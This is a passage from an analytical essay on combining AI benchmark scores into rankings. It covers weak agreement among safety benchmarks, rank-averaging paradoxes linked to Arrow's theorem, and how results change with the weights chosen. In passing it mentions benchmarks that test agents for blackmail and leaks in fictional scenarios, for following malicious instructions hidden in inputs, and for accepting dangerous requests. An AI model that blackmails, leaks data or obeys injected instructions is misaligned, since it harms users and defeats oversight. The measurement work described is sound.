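The closest evidence comes from safety benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The capability benchmarks ranked the models similarly, even across supposedly different abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, but safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. The accuracy score on a well-known test of social bias followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other tests of bias.

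*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between scores on three safety benchmarks for AI agents. The correlation with general knowledge depended on the measure. On a test of spotting unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions, accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly did not flag had a correlation of only 0.16. Models with more knowledge tended to do better at customer service tasks (0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

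Correlations between scores can be misleading when the sample of models is small. Two of the safety scores seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a general rating of models and their safety. But it measures what models are inclined to do, and a model may accept a dangerous request that it is able to refuse. Crisis handling involves both ability and inclination, because an assistant has to recognize the danger and then put the caller's safety ahead of a request for, say, a farewell letter. Unfamiliar diagnosis depends more on knowledge and reasoning, so it probably follows the common factor more closely. In principle, researchers could easily test this directly by adding a few hundred staged crisis calls and unusual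 cases to a standard battery, running it on 50 or more models, and computing the correlations.

Until someone measures how closely performance on crisis calls correlates with performance on everyday tasks, it would be unwise to assume that the weight given to crisis calls hardly affects how systems rank. If the correlation is closer to 0.1 than to 0.8, raising that weight from 0.1% to 80% could reverse the order of more than a third of all pairs of systems.

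### Tasks as voters

Some leaderboards avoid adding scores with different units by ranking the systems on each task and combining the ranks. Each task is then like a voter and each system like a candidate, so this method shares some well-known problems with elections.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a set of high-school history questions by accuracy, speed and brevity, then averaged the ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding a sixteenth model, Llama 2, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude, although neither model's results had changed. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down the speed ranking without affecting GPT-3.5's place there. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

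An invented example shows the arithmetic. Assistant A is better than B at letters and common complaints, while B is better at crisis calls. Then assistants C and D join. Both are worse than A and B at the first two tasks but fall between them on crisis calls:

| | Letters | Common complaints | Crisis calls | Average rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
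| A, after | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B overtakes A because the two new assistants rank between them on crisis calls, which widens the gap there from one place to three. In effect, this gives crisis calls more weight in the comparison of A with B, although nobody decided to change the weights.

Comparing systems two at a time and counting which wins on more tasks avoids this problem, because the result for A and B doesn't depend on C and D. But the results can form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

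Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect these problems to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. If the tasks can rank three or more systems in any order, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If every task favours A over B, A finishes ahead of B.
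- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Majority voting across measures can sometimes work because real results don't include every possible ranking of systems. Gordienko and colleagues show that it works if the systems can be lined up so that, on each measure, one system does best and the others do worse the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in about 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tested.

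Averaging scores on a fixed scale also avoids both problems, since a new system can't change the totals of A and B. But the order still depends on the weights. Zhang and Hardt measured this dependence by adding random errors to the answer keys. If half of a task's answers become random, every model's score moves halfway towards chance. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between them halve. This has the same effect on the overall ranking as halving the task's weight.

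They then searched for the mixture of errors that would reorder each benchmark most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six tasks and 100 closely matched models, letting one task count up to twice as much as another could reorder 13% of pairs and move one model about 45 places. Among the benchmarks they tested, the ranking could change more when the tasks ranked the models more differently, as Wilks's result would lead us to expect. These are worst cases, so an ordinary disagreement about weights would usually change the ranking less.

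Average scores are therefore a better starting point than average ranks for judging one system against a human standard. The verdict on a system's generality shouldn't change because a competitor has joined the leaderboard.

### Reporting a range of weights

People who can't agree on weights may still agree on a decision. Dawes describes a 1970s dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. Officers wanted one that would stop an attacker, while opponents worried about severe injuries and harm to bystanders. Two researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point, then weighted the three points equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, so everyone had a reason to prefer it, whatever their weights. For only eight bullets was there no alternative that was better on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights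 would have led to one of those eight. Choosing among them still required deciding how much each point mattered.

The same method works for AI. Wang and colleagues published scores for 18 models on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it avoids carrying out harmful tasks. Combining the two scores with every possible pair of weights gives six different winners:

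| Weight on AgentHarm | Highest total |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| 10–20% | Qwen2.5 72B |
| 20–50% | Nova Lite |
| 50–71% | o3-mini |
| 71–85% | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Over 85% | Llama 3.1 8B |

The other 12 models never come first, so a developer who cares only about these two scores can rule them out without choosing the weights. The table also shows the weights at which people with different priorities would choose different models. Someone who prefers Claude 3 Haiku to o3-mini has to believe that AgentHarm deserves at least 71% of the weight.

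Varying the weights can't show whether the scores measure the right thing. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it was also among the weakest on science questions. AgentHarm gives a better safety score to a model that completes less of a harmful task, so Llama may have scored well partly because it wasn't able to complete the tasks.

To judge whether a system reaches a given level, the tester can report its highest and lowest totals across a stated range of weights. If no ability can count more than twice as much as another, GPT-5's total lies between 48% and 66%. It would pass a threshold of 45% and fail one of 70% under all such weights, but whether it passed a threshold of 60% would depend on the weights chosen.

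Someone still has to choose the range of weights. A limit of two to one seems reasonable for ten broad abilities, but it would exclude most of the rules in the medical example, where the weight of crisis calls varied by a factor of about 800. Counting how many sets of weights favour each verdict doesn't help either. If 90% of randomly chosen sets put a system above the threshold, that doesn't mean the system is 90% likely to be general, because the right weights were not chosen at random.

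The evidence can also support some totals in such a range better than others. A year of jobs is enough to measure the medical assistant's frequency-weighted total precisely, but its loss-weighted total of 54.1% depends mostly on ten crisis calls. The true figure could be from about 29% to 79%, an uncertainty as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest totals in the original comparison.
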